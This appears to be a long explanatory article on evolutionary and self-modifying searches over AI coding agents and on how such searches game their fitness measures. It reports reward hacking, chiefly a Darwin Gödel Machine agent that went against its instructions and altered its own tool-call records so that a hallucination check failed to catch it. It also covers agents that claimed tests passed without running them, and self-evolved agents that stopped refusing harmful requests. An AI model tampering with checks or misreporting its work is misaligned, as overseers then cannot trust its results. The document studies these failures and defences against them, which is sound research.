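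An idle part can still be harmful. Suppose the charger robot has a sensor for floor color and evolves on a black floor, where the sensor always reads zero. A connection from that sensor to a wheel has no effect in any trial, so mutations can change its weight freely. On a white floor, the same connection may steer the robot into a wall. An experimenter who did a lesion study on the black floor, cutting the connection and watching for a change in behavior, would find no change.

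## How does it find the structure of an agent built around a language model?

A neural network still runs after a small random change to its weights, but a small random change to a program's text usually stops the program from running, so blind mutation is nearly useless when the genotype is code. Evolutionary searches for language-model agents therefore use a language model to write the mutations. The model reads a parent's code, often with a record of where the parent failed, and writes a changed version. Fitness comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks whose results a program can check.

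*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training, which changes the model's weights, from methods that change the harness, which the paper calls the scaffold. Changes to the harness are usually faster and easier to undo. The searches compared below keep the weights frozen.

This work often uses two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. In each SWE-bench task, the agent gets a real software project and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check whether its edits solve the problem. Polyglot's exercises are shorter, cover several programming languages, and mostly involve writing a solution in a single file.

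### One generation of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these searches is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built to evolve coding agents. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the DGM makes the change and tests the result.

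The archive starts with one simple agent. In the SWE-bench experiment, that agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and replacing their entire contents. Over 80 iterations, the DGM produced 80 new agents.

An iteration begins with the choice of a parent. Let αᵢ be the fraction of tasks that agent i solved, and nᵢ the number of its children that can still edit code. The program computes

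sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))),

wᵢ = sᵢ / (1 + nᵢ),

pᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where pᵢ is the probability of choosing agent i. Suppose the archive holds only two agents. Agent A solves 50 percent of the tasks and has five working children, so s is 0.5 and w is 0.5/6 = 0.083. Agent B solves 30 percent and has no children, so s and w are both 0.119. The program picks B with a probability of 59 percent, although A is much the better agent. If neither had children, A would be the parent 81 percent of the time. B becomes the likelier choice once A has four children. Fitness sharing in NEAT has a similar effect, since it also limits how many offspring a crowded design can have.

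The next step is mutation. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, and the hidden tests for that task with their results. It proposes one improvement to the agent and writes it as the kind of request that programmers file with a software project. The parent then has to carry out this request on its own code. The benchmark requires the same kind of work on other people's software, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself.

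Evaluation runs in stages to save money. Every new agent attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140. The score depends only on the number of tasks solved, so losing a safety check would not in itself lower it, and a solution that games the tests would count as much as an honest one.

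The program stores every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. On SWE-bench, 51 percent of the new agents met this condition. Two agents in the final winner's line of descent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained, and from which parts

The best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the starting agent, which the search's designers had deliberately kept simple. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The changes included an editing tool that could view selected lines and replace a single passage, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and used another model to choose the best one. OpenHands, an agent that people had designed around the same model, solved about as many of the same tasks, 51.0 percent.

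These scores somewhat overstate the winning agent's ability, because the search picked it by its results on the same tasks. On Polyglot, where the agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini during evaluation, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the search's own tasks but from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. The SWE-bench score is based on 200 tasks from only three software projects.

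Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the search with parts missing.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the search needs both the archive and self-modification. The table supports this for the archive. Without one, a bad edit becomes the starting point for all later edits. Always returning to the best agent so far avoids that problem and recovers most of the archive's benefit, and letting the search also start from weaker agents adds another 8 to 10 points.

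Self-modification accounted for less than half of the DGM's improvement on each benchmark. When the unimproved starting agent wrote all the modifications, the search still gained 19 of the full DGM's 30 percentage points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so its lead there is probably real, but Zhang and colleagues report no standard deviations for the reduced versions.

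### Evolving whole agents or only their prompts

The version with a fixed modifier copies Meta Agent Search, an earlier method from Hu, Lu and Clune's *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). Each candidate is a single code function that takes a task, can call language models and tools, and returns an answer. A "meta agent" reads the archive of earlier candidates, describes an idea for a new one, writes the code and refines it up to five times if necessary. The search never changes the meta agent. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarizes the loop as sample, evaluate and iterate, with every candidate added to the archive along with its score.

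In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent is given the archive and chooses what to build on, with no formula for selecting a parent. Its instructions encourage it to try interestingly new designs, so selection depends partly on the language model's judgment of what is interesting. When Zhang and colleagues tested this approach within the DGM, it roughly doubled the starting agent's score on both benchmarks.

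*GEPA* (2025) varies much less, evolving the prompts within a program but not its code. A language model reads records of the system's attempts, including its reasoning and tool outputs, describes what went wrong, and proposes a new prompt to test. GEPA then combines lessons from the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every task. If one prompt solves tasks 1 to 6 and another solves only tasks 7 to 9, both are on the frontier, although the second has the lower average. MAP-Elites can likewise keep a specialist alongside a candidate that is better overall.

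GEPA outperformed MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimizer at the time, by over 10 percent, and by 12 percent in accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. It also beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that used 24,000 trial runs. A score shows only that something was wrong, but a written diagnosis of one failure can also show what to change.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

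The DGM treats a high score as a sign that an agent will have good offspring. That need not be true, for example if an edit raises the score but leaves the code hard to extend. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, instead judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The search varies the agent's code just as the DGM does, but the estimate that guides the choice of parent is

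passed tests in the clade / all tests in the clade.

Suppose agent A passed 30 of 60 tests and its two children passed 24 each. Its clade passed 78 of 180, or 43 percent. Agent B passed 24 of 60, but its two children passed 33 and 36, so its clade passed 93 of 180, or 52 percent. The DGM's formula makes A nearly twice as likely as B to be chosen as the parent, although B has the higher clade estimate.

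The program chooses each parent by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centered near the success rate of that agent's clade, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. The distribution is wide when the clade has had few tests and narrows as tests accumulate, so little-tested clades still have a chance of being chosen. As the budget runs out, the program favors clades with high success rates more consistently.

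The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. A limit of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents, compared with about 13 if each agent took 60 tests.

Wang and colleagues checked how well the estimate that guides each method's search predicts the best score an agent's descendants reach. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, with more weight given to estimates based on more tests, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade estimate and 0.29 for the DGM's score. Without this weighting, the correlations were much closer, at 0.51 and 0.41. On Polyglot, the clade estimate had a clearly higher correlation with or without the weighting.

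With the same starting agent and 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine went from 40.0 to 56.7 percent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM went to 53.3 percent, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, they went from 20.3 percent to 30.5 and 27.1 percent, respectively. The difference in processor time is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours on SWE-bench compared with the DGM's 1,231, and 347 hours on Polyglot compared with 2,385. Part of this difference comes from running tests and modifications in parallel, which has nothing to do with clades.

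Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to the true long-run value of every clade could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters and that tests are repeatable. The actual search has only an estimate of each clade's value, based on past tests.

### Making the modification procedure evolve

In the DGM, the step that turns a failure into a request for improvement is fixed, and people wrote it for coding agents. The method also relies on coding being both the task and the skill needed for self-modification. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at rewriting its own program.

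*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a task agent, which solves the problems, and a meta agent in one editable program. The meta agent rewrites the whole program, including itself. The archive and the choice of parents work much as in the DGM, and in the main experiments the meta agent cannot modify them or the evaluation.

Hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain similar to the DGM's. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also used two tasks outside ordinary coding, which were predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the reward had to make the robot walk forward, while in the final test it had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on the test tasks.

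| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

On paper decisions, the starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were not in the required format, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out. Guessing at random between "accept" and "reject" would score about 0.5, so a large part of the rise to 0.710 may come from learning how to answer. Hyperagents clearly beat the unchanged DGM, but their lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant on either task. The benefit so far is that nobody has to adapt the procedure by hand.

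A transfer test gives better evidence that the procedure itself improved. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and used them to produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed and allowed 50 iterations. The score rose by 0.620 with the evolved meta agent and the original task agent, but by only 0.100 with the original meta agent and the evolved task agent. The evolved meta agents had added a record of past scores and a memory for notes on what had worked, both of which are useful for any task.

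The evolved hyperagents' advantage was mostly speed. When the meta agent could keep changing and the search ran for 200 iterations, they reached 0.640 and the original hyperagent reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not yet show accelerating self-improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the same division of labor to designing optimization algorithms, with parent selection modeled on the DGM's.

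### A single agent that rewrites itself

An agent can also change its own harness without a population. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several such systems, including Gödel Agent and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which edits its entire codebase. One step of this process looks like one step of the DGM, in that the agent reads feedback, rewrites some of its code and continues with the new version.

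The methods differ in how they treat a change that makes the agent worse. The DGM without an archive keeps the latest version as long as it can edit code, whatever its score. Variants don't compete, so there is no selection by score, and any new tendency comes from the feedback and the language model's judgment of what would be an improvement. The DGM version that Zhang, Hu and colleagues built to imitate SICA does select by score, but it always uses the best agent so far as the parent. A population search can return to an agent that looked unpromising 50 iterations earlier.

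Even in a population search, selection contributes less to an agent's design than it does in neuroevolution. NEAT mutates networks at random, so the task can influence a network's design only through the scores, and even pole balancing took thousands of evaluations. The DGM produced 80 agents, far too few to find a working program by chance, so most of the design must come from the models that propose and write the changes.

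These models also follow instructions. In the DGM, the designers use the diagnosis prompt to instruct o1 to propose general improvements and avoid fixes that suit only one software project. This preference affects every mutation, although it is not part of the fitness function.

### How much comes from the search and how much from the model

Because the harness is separate from the model, researchers can replace either one and keep the other. Zhang, Hu and colleagues put different models into both the starting harness and the evolved one. Wang and colleagues did part of the same test on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks.

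| Benchmark and model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5 mini (used in search) | 44.0% | 49.0% |
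| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5 | not reported | 57.3% |

The harness greatly affects performance on SWE-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting harness, but gained 40 points in the evolved one. This is probably because SWE-bench tasks involve large projects, where a tool that can only overwrite whole files hampers any model.

On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting harness raised the score by more than the 16.5 points the search had gained with o3-mini. The evolved harness then added only about one point for either Claude model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but the much smaller gain suggests that the search had mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. On SWE-bench Lite, changing the model also added more than the search did, 8.3 points compared with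 5.0.

Some of the gain from search also comes from spending more on each task. An agent that makes several attempts and picks the best calls the model more often. Zhang, Hu and colleagues confirm that their better agents cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. A fair test would give the starting agent the same budget, for instance by letting it make repeated attempts.

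A better starting agent leaves the search less room for improvement. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the starting agent solved 40 percent of the tasks with GPT-5 mini, and the DGM added 13 points instead of 30, though with a different budget and fewer tasks. Wang and colleagues then ran their own method ten times longer on all 500 tasks of the benchmark, and the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a search would add to a stronger model.

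## How do evolved agents score well without doing what the designer wanted?

In the charger example, the robot parked against the partition scored 4.9 out of 5 and never charged. Researchers have seen real cases like this since the 1990s. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, chosen from 90 submissions, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They think the most common surprise is that people selected for something other than what they intended. Because they picked the best stories, the collection shows how specification gaming happens but can't show how often it does.

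### Four cases from digital evolution

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump. His first fitness function was the greatest height a creature's center of gravity reached during the test. It usually produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but sometimes it produced tall towers that never moved, because their center of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then scored creatures by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times higher. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Karl Sims had run into a similar problem in 1994, when he rewarded average speed over the ground and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over.

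A second case comes from GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, the fitness function compared a repaired program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files on the same computer. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, but the researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, and without them the fitness function gave every candidate a perfect score.

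Agents can also score well because of an error in the simulator. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. A good controller had to stop the aircraft quickly with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected to need many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. After finding no error in the evolutionary algorithm, he examined the simulator and found that the controllers were applying a force so large that the number no longer fit in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore computed no stress for a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.

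Some unexpected behaviors are good solutions. Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find many ways for a six-legged robot to walk, so that it could switch gaits if it was damaged. They sorted the gaits into cells by how often each foot touched the ground. They expected the cell for gaits in which no foot touched the ground to stay empty, but the search filled it. A video showed the simulated robot lying on its back and walking on its elbows. This was a real gait that met the stated condition, and a robot with damaged feet might need it.

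The elbow-walker and the toppling pole both scored well, so their scores can't be used to tell which one did what the designer wanted. Suspicion is also unreliable. When Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution that seemed to have too few rules to be correct, his team expected to find an error in the fitness function, but the solution passed every possible test case. In each of these cases, someone had to compare the behavior with what the designer wanted. People tend to do that when a result looks too good, so an exploit that raises the score only modestly is more likely to go unnoticed.

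Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended task. A tower doesn't need to coordinate its parts, whereas a jumping creature has to time its push-off. A search is also more likely to find a behavior first if more genotypes produce it. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots with two light sensors, much like the charger robot, and expected them to steer toward the light as the robot with crossed wires does. Many approached it by spinning in loops instead, because spinning works for a very large range of connection strengths, while steering directly requires a delicate balance between the two sides. The spinning robots did what the designers wanted, but a search can find an exploit first for the same reason if more genotypes produce the exploit than the intended behavior.

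### A perfect score in the Darwin Gödel Machine

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, gathers 26 accounts from other kinds of machine learning and argues that language models can make such failures worse. One reason is that random mutations don't depend on the fitness function, but a language model that writes mutations can read code and work out what earns points.

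Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they used the DGM to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. For example, it could report that software tests had passed when it had never run them. Each new agent attempted three coding tasks, and a program checked the logs for invented tool use. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding the fault and, once it had done so, up to 1 more for using tools throughout. Its score was the average over the three tasks.

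The search ran for 150 iterations. Agent 96 got the second-highest score, 1.67, by making up fewer tool calls, without gaming the score. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool calls, and later agents in the line tried ways to deal with made-up calls, such as deleting text about them. Agent 114 got the top score, a perfect 2.0, after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it still made up tool calls. It had gone against its instructions and changed its record-keeping so that the check lacked the information it needed.

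Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification. They found that agents gamed the check more often when they could see the code, but they give no figures. Hiding the code did not protect the records that the check relied on, because the agent's own code produced them and the agent could edit them.

### How an exploit passes to descendants

An offspring starts as a copy of its parent, so it has the parent's exploit unless a mutation removes it. Such a mutation usually lowers the score. If a child of agent 114 restored the records and reduced the fault as much as agent 96 did, it would score 1.67, below its parent, although it would be the better agent. The DGM reduces this problem by keeping both agents in its archive and choosing parents with a formula that levels off at high scores, which makes the child nearly as likely to reproduce as its parent. A search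 that favors the top scorers more strongly would mostly choose parents that have the exploit.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an exploit can spread, using 600 runs in which a language model evolved programs for five tasks. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions, scored by throughput. The highest-scoring program scheduled only 3 of them, and the scorer accepted it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the score that exploit produced. Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task.

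The exploit also distorted the comparison between search methods. With one method, the best evolved program scored 5.06 times as high as the best program from independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from scratch. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02. They had to leave out three runs because every program in the upper part of the archive used the exploit.

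A successful exploit can drive sound candidates out of the population. This happened in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), which evolved programs that decide what a language model drops from its working memory. The evaluator did not enforce a rule about the programs' output. The search found a sound program at iteration 1073 but later discarded it, and the program from iteration 1264 got its score through an exploit. The researchers reported the earlier program instead and acknowledged that one run cannot show whether it was more than luck.

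Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, use the term "capability ratchet" for the tendency of a dangerous tool to stay in every later generation once it has proved useful. Keeping an archive of older agents makes this easier to reverse, if someone notices it. Exploits can also spread without inheritance. When the GenProg candidate deleted the correct outputs, programs that shared no ancestor with it also got perfect scores, so removing its descendants would not have corrected the population.

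### A model of search toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, give a mathematical account of what happens when a lineage improves quickly by a faulty standard. In their model, each individual chooses action a with probability f and action b otherwise. In each generation, a is the right action for everyone with probability p, and b is right with probability 1 − p. Individuals that chose correctly have m offspring each, and the others have none. A lineage whose members always chose a would die out the first time b was right, so a lineage does best if its members divide between the two. Its expected logarithmic growth per generation is

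I_p(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is greatest at f = p. Growth regret is the amount by which a lineage falls short of that maximum:

R_p(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

This expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of f from p, a standard measure of the loss from acting on one set of probabilities when another is true. It is zero only when f equals p. Close to p, it increases with the square of the error, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the lost growth.

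After the environment changes, one lineage has an outdated f. In each generation it produces n variants, each of which moves f a random fraction of the way toward a target p. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to p, and learning then closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. A second lineage already has the best behavior and never changes. Each lineage grows or shrinks according to its actual number of offspring. In the misspecified version of the model, the evaluator's target is p̃ instead of p, and both search and learning move f toward p̃.

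Lo and Zhao's Theorem 5 covers a lineage whose evaluator is incorrect. The lineage's measured regret, R_p̃(f), shrinks exponentially toward zero, as fast as with a correct evaluator, and faster with more variants. Its true regret settles at R_p(p̃), which is above zero. The regret of the whole population still goes to zero, at the rate 2R_p(p̃), because the well-adapted lineage outgrows this one.

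Suppose the best behavior is 0.60, the lineage starts at 0.40, and the evaluator's target is 0.70. In Lo and Zhao's baseline, each generation has one variant, which covers at most half of the gap, and learning closes a tenth of what remains. For simplicity, this example assumes the variant always covers its average, a quarter of the gap.

| Generation | Behavior f | Measured regret | True regret |
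|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.184 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.084 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.039 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.658 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.694 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 0 | 0.023 |

Measured regret falls in every generation, but true regret almost disappears around the third generation, as the lineage passes 0.60, and then rises again. Someone who followed only measured regret would have no reason to stop at the third generation. The lineage still ends with lower true regret than it started with, because 0.70 is closer to the best behavior than 0.40. If the target were above about 0.78, it would end with higher true regret than it started with.

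With random draws, measured regret falls by 56 percent per generation (a long-run rate of about 0.82). Selection on real outcomes reduces the population's true regret by 4 percent per generation (a rate of about 0.045). If the well-adapted lineage starts with one individual in 10,000, as in Lo and Zhao's baseline, it needs roughly 400 generations to make up half the population. Producing more variants brings the other lineage to 0.70 sooner but doesn't speed up the correction. A smaller error by the evaluator does less harm but takes longer to correct, because the well-adapted lineage then has a smaller advantage.

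The correction works only if the population already contains a lineage with the right behavior and that lineage's growth depends on real outcomes rather than on the evaluator. The first condition is necessary because the model has no mutation that could create such a lineage. Most evolutionary searches fail the second because the fitness function decides which candidates reproduce. If the evaluator chose the parents in this example, a lineage scoring 0.60 would lose to one scoring 0.70, and nothing in the search would reverse the result.

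In this simple model, the evaluator is always wrong by the same amount, and every variant moves toward the target. The model does not cover interference with the measurement itself, which is what Agent 114 did. The theorem still shows that faster search does not correct a wrong target, even when the search works as intended.

### Hidden checks, held-out tests and tests that change

Hiding the checking code should help most when a language model writes the mutations, because the model then can't read the code to find ways around it. But this cannot prevent gaming altogether, because the scores alone can be enough to guide the search. Krcah's creatures had no access to the fitness function, and random mutation still found a way around both of his versions of it. Digital organisms have also evolved to behave differently during a test.

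Computing the score from things that candidates can't change gives stronger protection. In *Progress over Points* (2025), candidates may rewrite any part of a program that trains a language model, but at run time the evaluation environment sets the training data, the validation data and the formula for the error, overriding any changes the candidate made to them. A log of tool calls kept outside the agent would have given the DGM's check similar protection.

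Testing agents on tasks held out from the search can expose those that contain answers to particular tasks. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search that reached a perfect score on 30 security-related coding tasks, up from 46.7 for the original harness, but the perfect score was an artifact. When the researchers ran the DGM, it also repeatedly produced agents with the search tasks' crash pattern hard-coded. The researchers therefore judge security on tasks that the search does not optimize for.

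The agents in the DGM's main experiments did fairly well on a test of this kind. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, about twice as much as the starting agent and nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. That would be hard to explain if the search had mainly found tricks specific to SWE-bench. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5 percent of SWE-bench, only 4.5 points more than the starting agent. The small gain is weak evidence of gaming, because it could also reflect the different skills the two benchmarks require.

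New tasks do not help expose an exploit when the same faulty checker scores them. Agent 114's exploit concerned the records, so it would probably have earned a perfect score on three hundred new tasks too. Held-out tests also lose their value if researchers use the results to choose parents, because the tests then become part of the fitness function and the search can start to favor agents that exploit them.

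Another approach is to inspect candidates before they reproduce. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents Vesper, a search in which a separate agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. This keeps exploits from being inherited, whereas a check on the final winner may come after every sound lineage has disappeared. However, the inspector can only bar exploits it recognizes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use the program-evolving system AlphaEvolve, describes an agent that reviewed each experiment's setup for known loopholes before the search began. It caught many of them, but exploits remained common during the searches, including a program that one user found had redefined what the length of a list meant.

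Rerunning a program and checking its output can catch exploits that an inspector misses in the code. Oved and colleagues reran a candidate only when it would otherwise have become the best so far, which took about six reruns per search instead of two hundred. They suggest recording during the search how much of the task each candidate completes, which would make the reruns unnecessary. But on another task in their audit, a program misreported its costs and rerunning it reproduced the false figure, so they had to compare its data with the real network.

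Tests can also change as the agents do. Zhang and colleagues propose evolving the tasks alongside the agents, but they have not tried it. Evolving tests need their own fitness function, which can also be wrong. In SAFE, for example, the evolved scoring functions were not rewarded for leading robots to the goal. Most changes so far have been repairs people made after finding an exploit, as when Krcah replaced his first measure of jumping.

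Patching a loophole during a search does not by itself remove the advantage that strategies have already gained from it. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), an evolutionary search scores strategies under a set of patches for known loopholes, and the set can change from round to round. As the procedure is written, the search scores only the new strategy under the latest patches. An older strategy can therefore keep the points it earned through a loophole that has since been closed, and those points keep its chance of becoming a parent high. To prevent this, the search would have to rescore the whole population after each patch.

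## What happens to behavior that the fitness function does not score?

A search can make agents worse even when no candidate exploits a loophole. Designers usually want many things that the fitness function leaves out because they seem too obvious to score or are hard to measure. For example, a language model may refuse to write malicious code, but refusing does not raise its score if the score is based on coding tasks.

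### How unscored behavior disappears

Suppose the charger robot starts with a connection that slows it down near people, and the fitness function is still 5 − d. If nobody enters the room during the trials, the connection doesn't affect the score, so mutations that break it are neutral, meaning selection doesn't remove them. If mutation has a 2 percent chance of breaking the connection in each generation, the chance that a lineage still has it after 50 generations is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. Mutation can also repair the connection, but many more mutations break a particular behavior than restore it.

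If people do walk through the room, a robot that brakes for them ends its 30 seconds farther from the charger, so selection favors robots that don't brake. Braking can also disappear as a side effect of another change. A mutation that makes the wheels respond more strongly to light may raise the score in an empty room and also overpower the braking signal.

Agents built around language models can also lose good behavior when they write down what they learn as rules that are too broad. An assistant praised for including every detail in one email may add an instruction to include every detail in all emails. That was right for the first email, but following the instruction could put a medical record in a later email that should have left it out.

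### Safety losses in agents that change themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for such losses in an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of calls to the model). In two of their experiments, they gave agents harmful coding requests before and after the agents improved themselves on ordinary programming tasks.

| What changed | Model | Requests refused | Harmful requests carried out |
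|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The memory contained strategies that the agent had distilled from three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. The workflow came from AFlow, a program that searches for the sequence of steps with the best coding score. After 20 iterations, AFlow had replaced a single call to the model with three independent attempts and a step that combined them. This last step tended to select the more detailed answer. When the request was for malicious software, it selected a working version over a harmless simulation that only printed text, even though nothing in the workflow's design looks dangerous.

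Shao and colleagues tested models that had updated their weights by training on problems they generated themselves. Safety declined in all of them, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In Absolute Zero, where one model both writes and solves coding problems, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps.

Memory can change behavior more suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent's behavior was stable until about the sixtieth, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Afterwards, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

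The tool experiments measured how often agents acted unsafely, but not whether they had become less safe. An agent first solved a harmless task, for which it could write and store a tool, and then got a similar task where a security flaw would matter. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average, with rates ranging from 56 to 76 percent. Some of these agents might have written equally unsafe code without a stored tool.

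### What SEABench compares

A before-and-after difference can also come from chance, since an agent may act differently when given the same request twice. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) therefore compared each self-editing agent with a copy that could not edit itself. The agents worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with 89 linked files of emails, calendars, finances and health records.

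The benchmark has 48 task sequences, one for each combination of three editable surfaces, four areas of work and four kinds of harm. The surfaces are the agent's instruction files, its memory procedures, and its tools and skills. In each sequence, the agent does five ordinary tasks, during which it can edit one surface in response to feedback, and then takes five safety tests with editing switched off. The agent can complete every test without doing harm. With three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna), this gives 720 tests.

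The self-editing agents completed 47.2 percent of the test tasks, compared with 35.7 percent for their twins. They also had 316 safety failures that a language-model judge attributed to their edits, while the twins had none. Edits to tools and skills led to failures in 56 percent of tests, edits to instructions in 39 percent and edits to memory in 37 percent. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. In the instruction files, rules containing words like "always" or "all future" often overrode an earlier safety notice.

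The twins failed none of the tests because of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. For each sequence, they started with 12 candidate tests and kept five that the twin had passed safely. A program then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the self-editing agent failed and the twin passed. It also favored ordinary tasks that led to edits relevant to the harm in question. This is a reasonable way to find out whether such failures exist, but 316 in 720 is not an estimate of how often they occur in normal use.

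Across every version of every test that the program tried, the self-editing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and the twins failed 833 (24 percent). Both failed 591 of these tests, only the self-editing agent failed 514, and only the twin failed 242. The ability to edit raised the failure rate by about a third, and much of the unsafe behavior occurred without it. Even this comparison may overestimate the effect, because the program was searching for tests that only the self-editing agent would fail. Many of the tests are also rewrites of one another, so the very small p-values that Das and colleagues report overstate the certainty.

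### What selection would add

Each agent in SEABench revises a single lineage without selection among rival versions, so the failure rates do not apply to population searches such as the DGM. AFlow is closer to those searches because it compares candidate workflows by score, but Shao and colleagues' result for it comes from one model and one type of task.

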